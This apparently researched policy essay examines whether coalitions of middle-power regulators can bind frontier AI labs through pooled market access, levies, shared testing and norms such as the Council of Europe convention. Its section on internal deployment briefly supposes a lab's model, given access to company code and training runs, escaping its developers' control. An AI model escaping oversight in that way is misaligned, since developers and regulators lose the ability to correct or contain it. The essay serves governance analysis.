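# Coalitions of Middle-Power Regulators and the Control of Frontier AI Labs

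## Middle powers, frontier developers and what it means to bind a lab

A coalition of regulators is a group of jurisdictions that align their rules on artificial intelligence (AI), or how they enforce them, to gain more influence over AI companies than any of them has alone. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, while people almost everywhere use those models and bear their risks. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and others have responded with laws, bills and guidance. Analysts disagree about whether these measures can change what the leading companies do, but few think that one such government could do so alone. At a meeting of policy advisers in Ottawa in June 2026, which BetaKit covered in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser said that if Canada's prime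 minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and took this as a reason to build a coalition.

### Who builds frontier models, and where

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability score. By that score, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. American companies still made the most powerful models in October 2026, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026).

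Money and hardware are concentrated in much the same places. Stanford HAI (2026) counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will spend over $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. It also cites a South Korean government tally of notable models released in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

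Location matters because a regulator's strongest powers stop at the border. If a company has offices and records on a government's territory, the government can inspect the offices, seize the records or make the company apply for a licence. American authorities can do all of this to a lab in California. They can also give it direct orders, as they did in June 2026 when they made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. A government in Paris or Brasília can control the products that enter its market by setting conditions for sale and telling its own banks, hospitals and ministries which ones they may use.

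By that point the lab has already fixed the properties that matter most. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. Their example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on training data and safety tuning, but the material can appear in any country the model reaches. States without a lab must therefore govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax".

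### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". Some define it by military and economic strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have mostly used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries whose rules may matter a good deal. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the world's most demanding duties for AI developers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

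They instead define a middle power by its position, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, a regulator or a regional influence that matters to the companies and states that build frontier models. This definition captures what Germany and Kenya have in common, since neither can intervene where a model is created. Its drawback is that it groups the EU, whose market no lab would give up lightly, with countries that a lab could leave with little loss.

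To decide whether a country "hosts no frontier developer", Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. France and Canada are borderline cases because France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks and that others can build into products). By published estimates, both companies fall below the threshold, so France and Canada remain middle powers.

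The threshold is rough, though. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which it labels speculative, put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. On those estimates, a strictly applied threshold that excludes Mistral would have excluded Alibaba too, and even GPT-5 would have fallen below it. Measured capability is the better guide, and it supports the same conclusion about France. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, against roughly 142 for a DeepSeek model and 143 for a Google one released the same month. Brookings also notes Mistral's growing reliance on two American companies, Nvidia for hardware and Microsoft for financing and business.

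Britain is arguably the harder case. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists those models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Parliament could in principle put duties on the company because its head office and many of its researchers are in Britain. Canada and Japan could not do the same to any lab of that rank. But DeepMind's American parent decides where to train models and employ people, and it could move sensitive work out of Britain if British law became a burden. It therefore makes sense to count the United Kingdom as a middle power, though one with more leverage than most over a frontier lab.

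### Three meanings of "binding a lab"

People who say that a coalition could "bind" the labs may have quite different results in mind.

The most modest form of binding changes only what a lab sells locally. A regulator might require a warning label, a filed risk assessment or the removal of a feature, and the lab might comply in that country while offering the unchanged model everywhere else. The lab can also decline to sell there. Complying locally gives users there some protection and costs the lab little, because it has already paid for training the model, which is the expensive part.

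A more ambitious aim is to change the model that the lab sells everywhere. If regulators require that a model be unable to help make a biological weapon, the lab may have to alter its training or its safety tuning. It could keep an unaltered version for other markets, but a single version might be cheaper. If the lab sells only the altered version, a rule made in Brussels or Seoul also protects people in countries that had no part in writing it.

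The most demanding sense of binding a lab covers what it trains and uses inside the company before it sells anything, which researchers call internal deployment. Pistillo (2025) recounts in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. The gap has since narrowed. The revised text of his chapter cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

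Even two months is a concern because of how labs use these models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that a company may run an internal model with fewer safeguards, sometimes in a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with any request. It may also let the model read the company's private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Some labs already use their models to help design the next ones; Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code. If a model with such access escaped its developers' control, or if AI-driven research outpaced people's ability to check it, the damage could begin before any customer had seen the product. An undetected flaw could also pass into later models.

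This is why internal use matters most for catastrophic risks that involve losing control of AI systems. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen usually needs a model that is on sale or free to download, so changing the released model would do more to reduce that danger.

Rules on market access give regulators little control over how a lab uses its models internally. These rules work by threatening lost sales, and a lab has no sales to lose on a model it keeps to itself. The lab may still earn revenue from older models, so a coalition could in principle make all access to its markets depend on good conduct inside the lab, but it would then have to find out what happens there. Products on the market generate user complaints, press coverage and tests by outside researchers, whereas an internal model generates none of these unless the company discloses something or an employee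 speaks up. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator must know that a system exists before it can demand information about it. It is also harder to decide when to require tests. A regulator can ask for them when a model is launched, but an internal model may move gradually from experiment to daily use while engineers keep retraining it, with no clear moment of deployment.

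Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act, the most far-reaching law that a middle power has passed on general-purpose models, covers internal deployment. The case for coverage is that the Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service in the Union for its own use, and that one of its recitals (the explanatory notes that open an EU law) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving outsiders and do not affect people's rights, and the Act also has exemptions for research. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models in operational use would come under the Act. However, every basis for coverage that Pistillo examines requires some link to Europe, such as staff there who use the system or receive its output, so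 the Act probably would not cover a model that a lab kept strictly within its Californian offices.

Even if the Act covers internal systems, regulators would learn little about them. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires labs to give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a system that stays internal, European officials would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents. The states that host the labs have only begun to require more disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither law gives officials an independent way to check them.

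### The forms a coalition can take

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued for "building coalitions that work" issue by issue. Hague (2026) takes up that line in his own case for middle-power cooperation. Members of such a coalition need not adopt identical laws. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) uses the term "functional equivalence" for different rules that achieve the same security and accountability.

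The most formal option is a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. A joint declaration is quicker but has no legal force. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission used one, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, to ask for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

Under mutual recognition, each member accepts tests that another has carried out, so a company needs to pass only once. The EU and Japan have done this since 2002 for some electrical and telecommunications equipment. There appears to be no such agreement yet for frontier models. Parallel enforcement requires no agreement, because several regulators act against the same company at about the same time, each under its own law. In early 2025 Italy's privacy authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot, and within weeks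 its South Korean counterpart had the app withdrawn from local app stores. The South Korean action bound DeepSeek only modestly, since downloads resumed that April after the company revised its privacy terms.

The remaining form is a network of testing institutes. The main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public bodies that study and test advanced models. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives November 2024 as the founding date and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but members dropped "safety" after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share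 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes does technical work. In its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same three standard tests on one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They recorded settings that can change a score, such as the randomness and maximum length of answers, and compared results from two software platforms. A later exercise, described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Another covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and tested for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic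 evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first shared guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance should make results from different testers easier to compare.

This is useful groundwork because mutual recognition requires comparable results. But neither the Network nor most of its members can order a lab to do anything. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The Network also includes the United States, so it is not a coalition of middle powers alone. NIST (2026), which houses the American member, has said that its centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

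### Four views, and where they part

Views on what middle powers should do with these tools fall into roughly four camps. The first argues that if enough jurisdictions set the same conditions for sale, labs would change their models for everyone rather than lose the revenue from those markets. The second would start with shared standards of acceptable conduct, hoping they will spread to labs and to Washington and Beijing without coercion. The third considers both approaches too weak and looks to stronger leverage, above all the chips and chip-making equipment that labs need and a few middle powers supply. The sceptics, of whom the policy analyst Anton Leicht is the most prominent, would have middle powers give up on binding labs from outside and concentrate on how their own societies use AI.

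Much of this disagreement is about facts. Pooling markets works only if members' rules are similar enough to amount to a single demand, and the mapping of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they are. It also requires labs to respond by changing the model, but they might be able to satisfy the regulator with paperwork or by blocking the model locally. All the camps except the sceptics need members who will hold firm if the United States threatens tariffs or cuts off access to its models, and such threats become more likely the more a measure hurts American companies. Other fields also provide evidence, since groups of states have tried to set rules for powerful industries without American support.

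## The case for pooling markets

If Canada alone demanded outside testing before release, a lab that objected could stop selling there. Advocates of pooling markets think a lab would have more reason to comply if many countries made the same demand, because it would risk losing all of those markets by refusing and would only have to do the testing once to satisfy them all.

### Bradford's conditions and what a coalition adds

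The idea grew out of research on the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the Union's borders. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, summarizes her two routes. Companies may apply an EU rule everywhere (the de facto effect), because a product that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the others too. Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law (the de jure effect). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread both ways. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

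Bradford thinks the effect depends on five conditions. The regulator must govern a market large enough that leaving it would hurt companies. It must be able to write technical rules and punish companies that break them. It must also want strict rules, since companies already meet lax ones. The activity it regulates must be unable to move elsewhere. Sales to European customers meet this condition because companies have to sell to them where they live, whereas a bank can book its trades in another country. Finally, it must be impossible or too expensive for companies to follow the rules in the regulated market and behave differently everywhere else.

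A coalition most obviously enlarges the market that a lab would lose by refusing its terms. It also makes those terms harder to avoid. A lab that gives up one country can redirect its sales staff and computing capacity to a neighbouring one, but it has fewer places to turn if the neighbours impose the same terms. Regulatory capacity improves too, though by less. Few governments can hire enough people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so members gain by sharing staff, methods and results. A member with no legal power to keep a model off its market can still contribute experts, but it adds nothing to the coalition's threat to exclude a lab's models.

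A coalition may set weaker rules than the EU would alone, because governments with different priorities tend to settle on what the most reluctant of them will accept. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes the middle powers outside the EU as favouring soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary commitments. Labs would find it easy to honour an agreement of that kind because it would require little of them.

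Whether a lab can behave differently in different markets depends mainly on the technology, however many countries join a coalition. An engineer can switch on a filter for a chatbot's answers in one country. A change to the training data affects every copy of the model, so a lab that wanted to avoid the change elsewhere would have to train a second version. A larger coalition can make that second version less worthwhile. If the rules cover 5% of a lab's sales, the lab has good reason to keep an unrestricted version for the other 95%. As the covered share rises, the unrestricted version earns less but costs the same to maintain. The lab could still sell it in the United States, though, and labs have sometimes delayed a product in Europe instead of changing it everywhere.

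Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied an extended form of this framework to AI three months before ChatGPT's release. They tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's planned AI Act would spread by both routes. They thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American technology companies whose products the draft classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models only after the study appeared, so it is now mainly of historical interest, and its reasoning about hiring tools does not settle how a lab would respond to a rule about training.

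Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. He finds the Act largely procedural and argues that regulators are so uncertain about AI that they will watch and borrow from one another instead of adopting a European template. This is a bigger problem for the EU's hopes of setting the world's rules than for a coalition. Governments that adjusted their rules by learning from one another could still present a lab with a single demand, provided they eventually agreed on a common text.

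### The lab's choice as a calculation

A simple inequality makes the argument more precise. A lab that cares only about profit will comply when

**p × V > C**

where V is the profit the lab would lose if regulators shut it out, p is the chance that they would really do so, and C is the cost of complying. A huge market gives no leverage if the lab thinks the regulators are bluffing, and a sincere threat from a tiny market will not justify an expensive change.

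Labs may also care about things other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, explains that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Such a company might follow a sensible rule even if it lost money by doing so, and might resist a profitable rule that it thought harmful.

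Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab earns $200 million a year in profit from each of six countries. Each country wants the lab to do extra safety work, which costs $250 million a year, and to pass a test, which costs $50 million. The lab thinks there is an even chance that a country would exclude it for refusing. If one country acts alone, the lab expects to lose $100 million by refusing and to spend $300 million by complying, so it refuses.

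If all six act but each wants different safety work, nothing improves, because the lab faces the same bad bargain six times. If they agree on the work but still run their own tests, the lab pays $250 million once and $50 million six times, or $550 million in all. Its expected loss from refusing is $600 million, so it is only just worth complying. With one shared test the cost drops to $300 million, and the lab has a clear reason to comply.

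| Invented example ($ million a year) | V | p | p × V | C | Does the lab comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 300 | No |
| Six countries, different safety work | 1,200 | 0.5 | 600 | 1,800 | No |
| Six countries, same work, separate tests | 1,200 | 0.5 | 600 | 550 | Yes, narrowly |
| Six countries, same work, one test | 1,200 | 0.5 | 600 | 300 | Yes |
| One leaves, threat stays credible | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 300 | Yes |
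| One leaves, threat loses credibility | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 | 300 | No |

The last two rows show what happens if one member drops out, perhaps because the lab has promised to build a data centre there. V falls by only a sixth, so the lab would keep complying if p held steady, but p probably would not. Companies in the five remaining countries would complain that competitors across the border had a better model. Their ministers would wonder who might leave next, and the lab would notice. Once it put the chance of exclusion below 30%, it would do better to refuse, even though five of the six countries had not changed their laws. V could also fall by more than the lab's sales in the departing country if companies elsewhere in the coalition reached the model through a subsidiary or reseller there.

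The example also assumes that p stays the same however many countries take part, but it could rise or fall as more join. Governments that act together need not fear being the only one to lose the model, but if every exclusion needs a fresh decision by six governments, any of them can stall it. A law that automatically closed all six markets after a failed test would make the threat more believable than a promise to consult would.

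### How much the coalition is worth to a lab

The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would together produce about 30% of the world's GDP that year, compared with about 26% for the United States and 17% for China. Roughly 950 million people live in the six jurisdictions. Adding India and Australia would raise the coalition's share of GDP to about 36%. Its members' economies differ greatly in size, however. Without the EU, the other five would have about an eighth of world GDP, while losing either Canada or Brazil would lower the coalition's share by only about two percentage points.

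Labs' revenue is less evenly spread than this. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a September report on its IPO filing by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Its total revenue that year was $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so foreign customers paid it about $1.5 billion. Its users are more widely spread. In Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, the United States accounted for only about 22% of Claude app use, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The gap between revenue and use probably arises because businesses that build on the models provide most of the revenue, and many of them are American.

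Anthropic has since grown so fast that the 2025 figures understate the revenue at stake. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The coalition's share can be roughly estimated by assuming that a third of revenue still comes from abroad and is split among countries in proportion to their GDP, excluding China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. The six jurisdictions would then supply a little over half of the foreign revenue, or about 18% of the total. At the third-quarter pace, that is roughly $12 billion a year.

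The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic may well record a sale as American when an American software company buys access to Claude and sells the finished product in Germany. An exclusion that covered products built on the model would therefore threaten more than the sales Anthropic records abroad. The Chinese report attributes about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales to distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, which both have offices and data centres in many of the countries concerned. Their presence should also raise p, because a regulator can order a local cloud provider to stop offering a model even if the lab has no staff in the country.

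V is lost profit, though, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Losing customers would still leave it worse off, because much of its spending goes on training models and on long contracts for computing power, which it would owe with or without its Brazilian users. It would save only the cost of serving them. The investment research company Sacra, in its profile *Anthropic*, puts the lab's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion for the quarter, or 58% of revenue. Each lost dollar of revenue would cost Anthropic 42 cents if all of that spending shrank in step with sales, and the whole dollar if none of it did. On these assumptions, V is between $5 billion and $12 billion a year.

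The shortage of computing power reduces how much a lab would lose if it gave up its European customers. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, and a lab that short of capacity can transfer it from European customers to others who are waiting. But Anthropic has also committed itself to $895.4 billion in computing purchases and leases, of which Sacra expects $69.8 billion to fall due within a year. If demand at home weakened, the company would need every large market to pay those bills.

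Whether a lab would comply to protect these sums depends on the rule. Suppose a programme of outside testing and reporting cost Anthropic $200 million a year. This figure is invented, but it is generous for a company with about 5,300 employees. Even if V were only $5 billion, Anthropic should comply if it saw more than a 4% chance of being excluded for a year.

Complying with a rule that delayed new models could cost a lab far more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a three-month delay had cost it all of that growth, compliance would not have been worthwhile at the lower estimate of V, even if exclusion were certain. At the higher estimate, it would have been worthwhile only if the chance of exclusion were at least about 45%. Pooled markets therefore seem to give regulators enough leverage to obtain tests, reports and better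 security, but far too little to make a lab slow down while its rivals carry on.

Some other labs have more to lose from exclusion from a market, and some have less. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI disclosed under the EU's Digital Services Act that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, although OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on them. Google can build its Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software, so excluding Gemini might disrupt businesses that are already very profitable. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about half of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese labs that let anyone download their models. They would lose few sales if they were shut out of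 a market, and their models would still be available there.

### What exclusion would cost the members

Governments can credibly threaten to exclude a lab only if they could live without its models. It makes sense for a member to carry out the threat when the harm avoided, plus the value of being believed next time, exceeds the loss to its own economy. If hospitals, banks and software companies have built their work around one model, that loss could be large and immediate, while the harm avoided may be a small chance of a kind of disaster voters have never seen.

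Competition between labs would make it easier for member countries to do without one lab's models. Companies often use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, Sacra reports, and move work between them when a new release changes which performs best. Sacra also cites a report that Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same business. If Anthropic refused the coalition's test and OpenAI passed it, most customers in member countries could switch at moderate cost, and OpenAI would gain the sales that Anthropic lost. Each lab's risk of losing customers to a rival is perhaps the best reason to think that a coalition would seldom need to carry out its threat.

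Coalition members would be much worse off if all the American labs refused together, or if Washington told them to. When the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its best models in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that foreign customers might drift towards homegrown models but that Europe had "no real answer". Mistral and Cohere could fill part of the gap with less capable models. Members could also run downloadable Chinese models on their own computers, as some American companies already do. But those models might also fail the coalition's safety test, and members would find it hard to exempt them after enforcing the test against American labs. American retaliation would add to the harm, and some members might give in.

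Over time, members can reduce their dependence. The CERRE paper recommends that the EU and the middle powers build a "credible countermodel" to the American and Chinese approaches, combining moderate regulation with competition law so that more companies supply AI. The paper is mainly concerned with a healthier market, but having more suppliers would also make it easier to exclude any one of them. The author thinks AI could become a commodity, with many companies offering similar products, but is not certain. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the views are the author's own.

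Waiting for that does not automatically improve a country's bargaining position. As people use AI more, the country's market becomes more valuable to a lab, but the country also becomes more dependent on the model and would suffer more from losing it. A coalition could limit the harm to its members by excluding only new models and letting existing customers keep the old ones, or by applying the exclusion to government purchases first. Either arrangement would leave the lab some revenue, which lowers V, but members would be much more likely to go through with the exclusion.

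### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) contains the most developed proposal for using market access in this way. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards of oversight and certify whole jurisdictions. A country would be certified if it had adequate rules for its own AI developers and enforced them. Members would then ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods' supply chains include AI. They could also stop exporting specialised hardware to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

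Several existing bodies work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks in those countries then find it harder to do business abroad. Both bodies check governments and leave them to check the companies.

This division of labour suits AI because only American authorities can inspect what a lab in San Francisco does with a model before release. Certification aims to give those authorities a reason to inspect by threatening trade that matters to the whole American economy. It therefore offers a way to oversee internal deployment without labs having to open their most valuable secrets to foreign inspectors.

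The design would require governments to agree on minimum standards and the organisation's auditors to be willing to fail a great power. Customs officers and regulators would also need some way to tell whether AI had gone into a product, which was already hard in 2023 and is harder now that AI writes a large share of the world's software. A strict reading of the import ban would cover so much of what the United States sells that the threat would be very hard to believe. In the inequality, V would become very large, but p would shrink towards zero. A coalition of middle powers would probably have to begin with a narrower ban, covering frontier models and the services that rely directly on them, and accept that this would put less pressure on Washington.

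### The logic of a trade club

The economist William Nordhaus addressed a similar problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Safer AI also benefits countries that do nothing to bring it about. If a coalition persuaded labs to prevent their models from helping to make biological weapons, countries outside the coalition would be safer too.

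Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would make staying outside expensive. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not depend on the carbon in the goods, since its purpose is to persuade governments to join. In his economic model, agreements without a penalty collapsed or achieved very little, while fairly small tariffs sustained a large coalition that cut emissions substantially.

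The scheme works only if the penalty hurts outsiders more than members and no member would be better off leaving. A modest tariff easily meets the first condition because members collect the revenue, and large importers may also push down the price that foreign sellers receive. But members that refuse a frontier model lose a useful product and collect no revenue. Nordhaus's argument therefore favours a levy over a ban.

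Suppose the six jurisdictions charged 10% on the revenue of any lab that had not passed their shared test. On the estimate above, Anthropic would owe about $1.2 billion a year. The levy would raise money and leave the model available, so Anthropic might think it 90% likely to be enforced, which gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion. A complete ban that it thought only 10% likely would have an expected cost of between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion. The rate and both probabilities are invented, but they show how a mild penalty that members are willing to apply can have a similar expected cost to a severe one they are reluctant to use. The lab could pass some of the charge on to its customers, which would weaken the effect, but those customers would then have a reason to move to a certified rival.

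A club also has to offer its members something that outsiders cannot get. Outsiders will also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, so mutual recognition is a better inducement. It would let a Canadian or French developer that passed the test at home sell throughout the club. Members could also share detailed test results and warnings about dangerous models, or buy computing power together at a discount. These benefits would matter most to small countries, which can least afford to test models themselves.

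Nordhaus accepted that his tariffs would require changes to international trade law, and an AI levy would also face legal challenges, particularly if it seemed to single out American companies. It would be easier to defend if it applied to every untested model, including those from member countries. Washington might still treat it as a tariff on American technology and retaliate. Pooling markets would also strengthen the incentive to test. By the same rough estimate, Canada acting alone would charge Anthropic about $77 million a year, much less than the $200 million assumed for the testing programme, so Anthropic would save money by paying the levy instead of testing. The UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil together would charge it about $490 million, even without the EU, which would make testing cheaper than paying the levy.

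## The case for setting norms first, and the Council of Europe convention

A levy on untested models would need new laws, officials to collect it and governments prepared for a dispute with the United States. Other advocates of cooperation would start with an easier step, a written agreement on what a responsible developer does, signed by as many governments as possible even if the United States and China refuse. They expect labs, courts, insurers and future governments to turn to that text when an accident leads them to look for a standard.

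### How a norm could come to constrain a lab

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the moral case in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal. Stubb said in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Neither man can force a lab to act, so their plan depends on changing what other people will accept from labs.

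Timing is central to the argument. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Advocates of early norms can take this as a reason to draft them now, because officials in a crisis have little time to draft and will use what they have, though it could also be a reason to wait. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what governments should report about radioactive releases that might cross a border. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government made no public statement for more than two days. By September negotiators had used the guidelines to draft a treaty on early notification, which took effect in October. But both superpowers belonged to the agency, so nobody had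 to persuade them to adopt a text that other countries had written without them.

An agreed text can change a lab's behaviour in several steps. Suppose governments agree that no company should release a frontier model until independent experts have tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Labs don't have to comply at first, but their employees, customers and rivals can now ask whether the test was done, and a chief executive who has publicly endorsed the text will find it awkward to release a model without the test. Some labs will comply at this stage, mainly because they already planned to do most of the work.

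A lab that skips the test also faces financial pressure if its model causes harm. Victims who sue for negligence must show that the lab fell short of reasonable care, and they could offer the text as evidence of what reasonable care meant. A court could find the lab negligent even if few of its competitors ran the test. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug companies had fitted them. An American judge could still ignore a declaration by foreign governments, but it would carry more weight if standards bodies and some of the labs had already adopted it.

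Insurers could make the lab feel this cost before anything went wrong, by charging more or refusing cover if it had not run the test. The lab's choice then resembles the one it faces when regulators threaten to shut it out of a market. It will run the test when

**q × D > C**

where C is again the cost of complying, q is the chance that an incident leads to a successful claim, and D is the extra money the lab would lose because it had ignored the standard. To use invented numbers again, suppose a test costs $50 million, the chance of a claim is 5% and ignoring the standard would add $2 billion to the damages. The expected loss is $100 million, so the lab should run the test, and no government has had to exclude anybody.

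Norms are weak when a company expects to pay little in damages for breaking them. A company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, so the threat of damages stops growing when the possible harm becomes catastrophic. Expected damages also shrink if the standard is vague. A court can find out whether a lab ran a particular test before a release, but it can do little to enforce a promise to take suitable precautions.

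The last step is for legislators to copy the norm into law, and this has happened at least once in AI. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework that set out which dangerous abilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. The EU's code of practice took up the idea in 2025, and that September California's SB 53 made a published framework compulsory for large developers. An unenforceable promise had become a legal duty for American labs in 16 months. This only partly supports the case for middle powers taking the lead, because a lab invented the practice and a US state made it compulsory.

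It is also unclear how many governments need to sign. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink suggested in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that a norm rarely starts to spread quickly until about a third of states have adopted it, which today would mean about 65 countries. They added that some states are "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Supporters of the landmine treaty could make progress without the United States because many other countries also laid mines. A norm about training frontier models has two critical states, the United States and China, and neither supports it.

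### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The most formal text that norm advocates have is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and has its own court in Strasbourg. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, described it in Irish Tech News as "an open treaty with a potentially global reach". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, celebrated the signing as the moment the EU's AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported.

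The convention's articles do not support her claim. Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, is much stricter on public bodies than on companies. Each party must apply the whole convention to its own authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a fraud-detection system for a welfare office. For all other companies, a party need only address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. This was a compromise. American negotiators, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well.

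Only three signatories appear to have filed a declaration on how they will apply the convention to companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors. The EU will do so too, through the AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. A party may change its declaration at any time.

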